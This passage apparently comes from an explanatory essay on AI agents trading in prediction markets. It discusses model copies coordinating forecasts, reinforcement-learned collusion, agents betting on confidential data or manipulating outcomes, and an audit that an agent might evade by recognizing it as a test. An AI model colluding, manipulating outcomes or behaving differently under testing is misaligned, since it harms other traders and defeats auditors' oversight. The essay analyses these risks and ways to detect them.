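Copies might also share a strategy. In the earlier example, where f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, a hundred independent forecasters bring the price to 60.1%, almost exactly the true chance. If 60 of them choose their forecasts together and the other 40 stay independent, the same calculation gives a price of about 67% and a true chance of about 63%.

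This result depends on how the copies choose their trades. If each copy treats the others' trades as fixed, it has little reason to exaggerate, even though the copies are identical. The larger distortion arises if an owner trains them on their combined profit, or if each copy accounts for the others doing as it does. How real trading systems would choose is an open question.

### Collusion without an agreement

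Separate AI traders might also learn to cooperate through repeated trading against each other. Galanis cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which AI speculators trained by reinforcement learning colluded and made the market less efficient. In experiments by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), algorithms that set the prices at which others could trade struggled to learn competitive pricing. Both studies involved financial assets, not contracts on events that traders could influence.

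Repetition could support a similar result in a forecasting market. In the earlier example, ten forecasters who agree to report 100% each have an expected loss of 0.200, and one who breaks the agreement cuts its loss to 0.166. But if the others respond by competing honestly from then on, each forecaster's loss would be 0.239 in every later round. Breaking the agreement would therefore reduce a forecaster's loss by 0.034 once and increase it by 0.039 in each later round, so the forecaster has no incentive to do it if there is at least a 47% chance of another similar question after each one.

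This calculation shows that collusion could be stable, but not that AI traders would discover it. Galanis's agents planned too poorly to suggest that they would work out how to collude, but reinforcement learning can reward collusion even if the agents never explicitly plan it. Zero-sum scoring provides little protection, because forecasters who all submit the same dishonest forecast still earn zero.

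Collusion would be harder on an exchange with many newcomers than in a closed market with ten permanent forecasters. To discourage it, a company running a closed market could replace some forecasters between questions, or keep them from seeing who made each past forecast.

### Who answers for an agent's trades

A fine or prison sentence can deter a human trader directly, but it affects an AI agent only if the people who own or train the agent respond to it. In recent cases, prosecutors could charge a person who both had the information and placed the bet. Money.bg describes a Google engineer charged in May with using confidential company data to win $1.2 million betting on which musicians would top Google's list of searches.

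If an AI assistant had read the same data at work and placed the bet by itself, it would be less clear whom to charge, because its owner might not have known about the trade and its developer might not have known about the data.

An exchange could avoid part of this problem by holding account owners responsible for whatever their agents do, and by taking back profits from manipulated outcomes without proving intent. Owners would then have a reason to restrict what their agents can do outside the market. These rules work best where the exchange knows who the owner is, as when an agent trades through its owner's brokerage account, but they work badly where people trade anonymously, as on Polymarket's overseas platform.

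Making owners responsible doesn't solve the problem of shared models. If a thousand customers each hold a small position and their agents, all running the same model, push an event the same way, perhaps none of the customers has broken a limit or intended harm. An exchange could cap the combined position of accounts running the same model, but it would have to know which model each account used. The model's developer is best placed to notice the pattern, if it can see what its customers' agents are doing.

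### How AI traders could make prices more reliable

Cheap forecasts could also make manipulation less effective. In the earlier example with b at $100, a trader who corrected a price of 55% to 50% expected to make only 50 cents, too little to pay even for an AI forecast. With b at $1,000, she would expect to make about $5, enough to pay for an AI forecast costing a few dollars but not for hours of human research.

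AI forecasts could also give traders an outside estimate on questions that have no other market. A second platform's prices seemed to help in a similar way in the Manifold experiment. The forecasts would help less if the AI system had used the manipulated price as evidence, or if most traders had bought the same forecast. None of the studies here measures how quickly AI traders correct a manipulated price in a live market.

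Many markets would benefit from more traders. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, reports that patchy trading gives individual trades an outsize effect on prices in markets on financial events. Galanis cites studies of conventional financial markets in which algorithmic trading made trading easier and helped prices absorb information. He also cites Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can discourage traders from gathering new information, perhaps because faster traders take much of the reward. More automated trading could therefore make a market easier to use without making its forecasts better informed.

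Keeping some human traders may help with this. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets on whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated. They trained software agents on 402 earlier replications, then let people trade alongside the agents on 30 new ones. The mixed markets matched or beat markets of agents alone, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so chance may explain those exceptions and some of the successes.

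AI could also make surveillance cheaper. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) identified informed traders from their trading behavior alone, in markets that used the logarithmic rule. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that high-frequency traders can already spot possible insiders on Polymarket and profit by following them. An exchange could use similar methods to decide which accounts to investigate. It would still need other evidence, since an unusually successful account may belong to an insider, a manipulator or a good forecaster.

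The most distinctive advantage of AI traders is that their owners can test them before they trade. An owner can have an AI trader make the same decision again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a person. Companies already test forecasting systems in a similar way, by resetting the system, changing its instructions or information, and running it again on the same past question.

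An auditor could test an AI trader for outcome manipulation by putting it in a simulated world where it can send messages and spend money, and running it many times with "yes" contracts, with "no" contracts and with none. If the trader acts differently outside the market depending on which contracts it holds, the bet is influencing its behavior. This would be stronger evidence of motive than investigators can usually get about a human trader.

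The test is still only a proposal, and passing it wouldn't prove that an agent was safe. The simulation might leave out the action that would be profitable in real life, or the agent might recognize it as a test. An owner could also change the agent after the test, so the exchange would need a way to check that the agent trading was the one that had passed.
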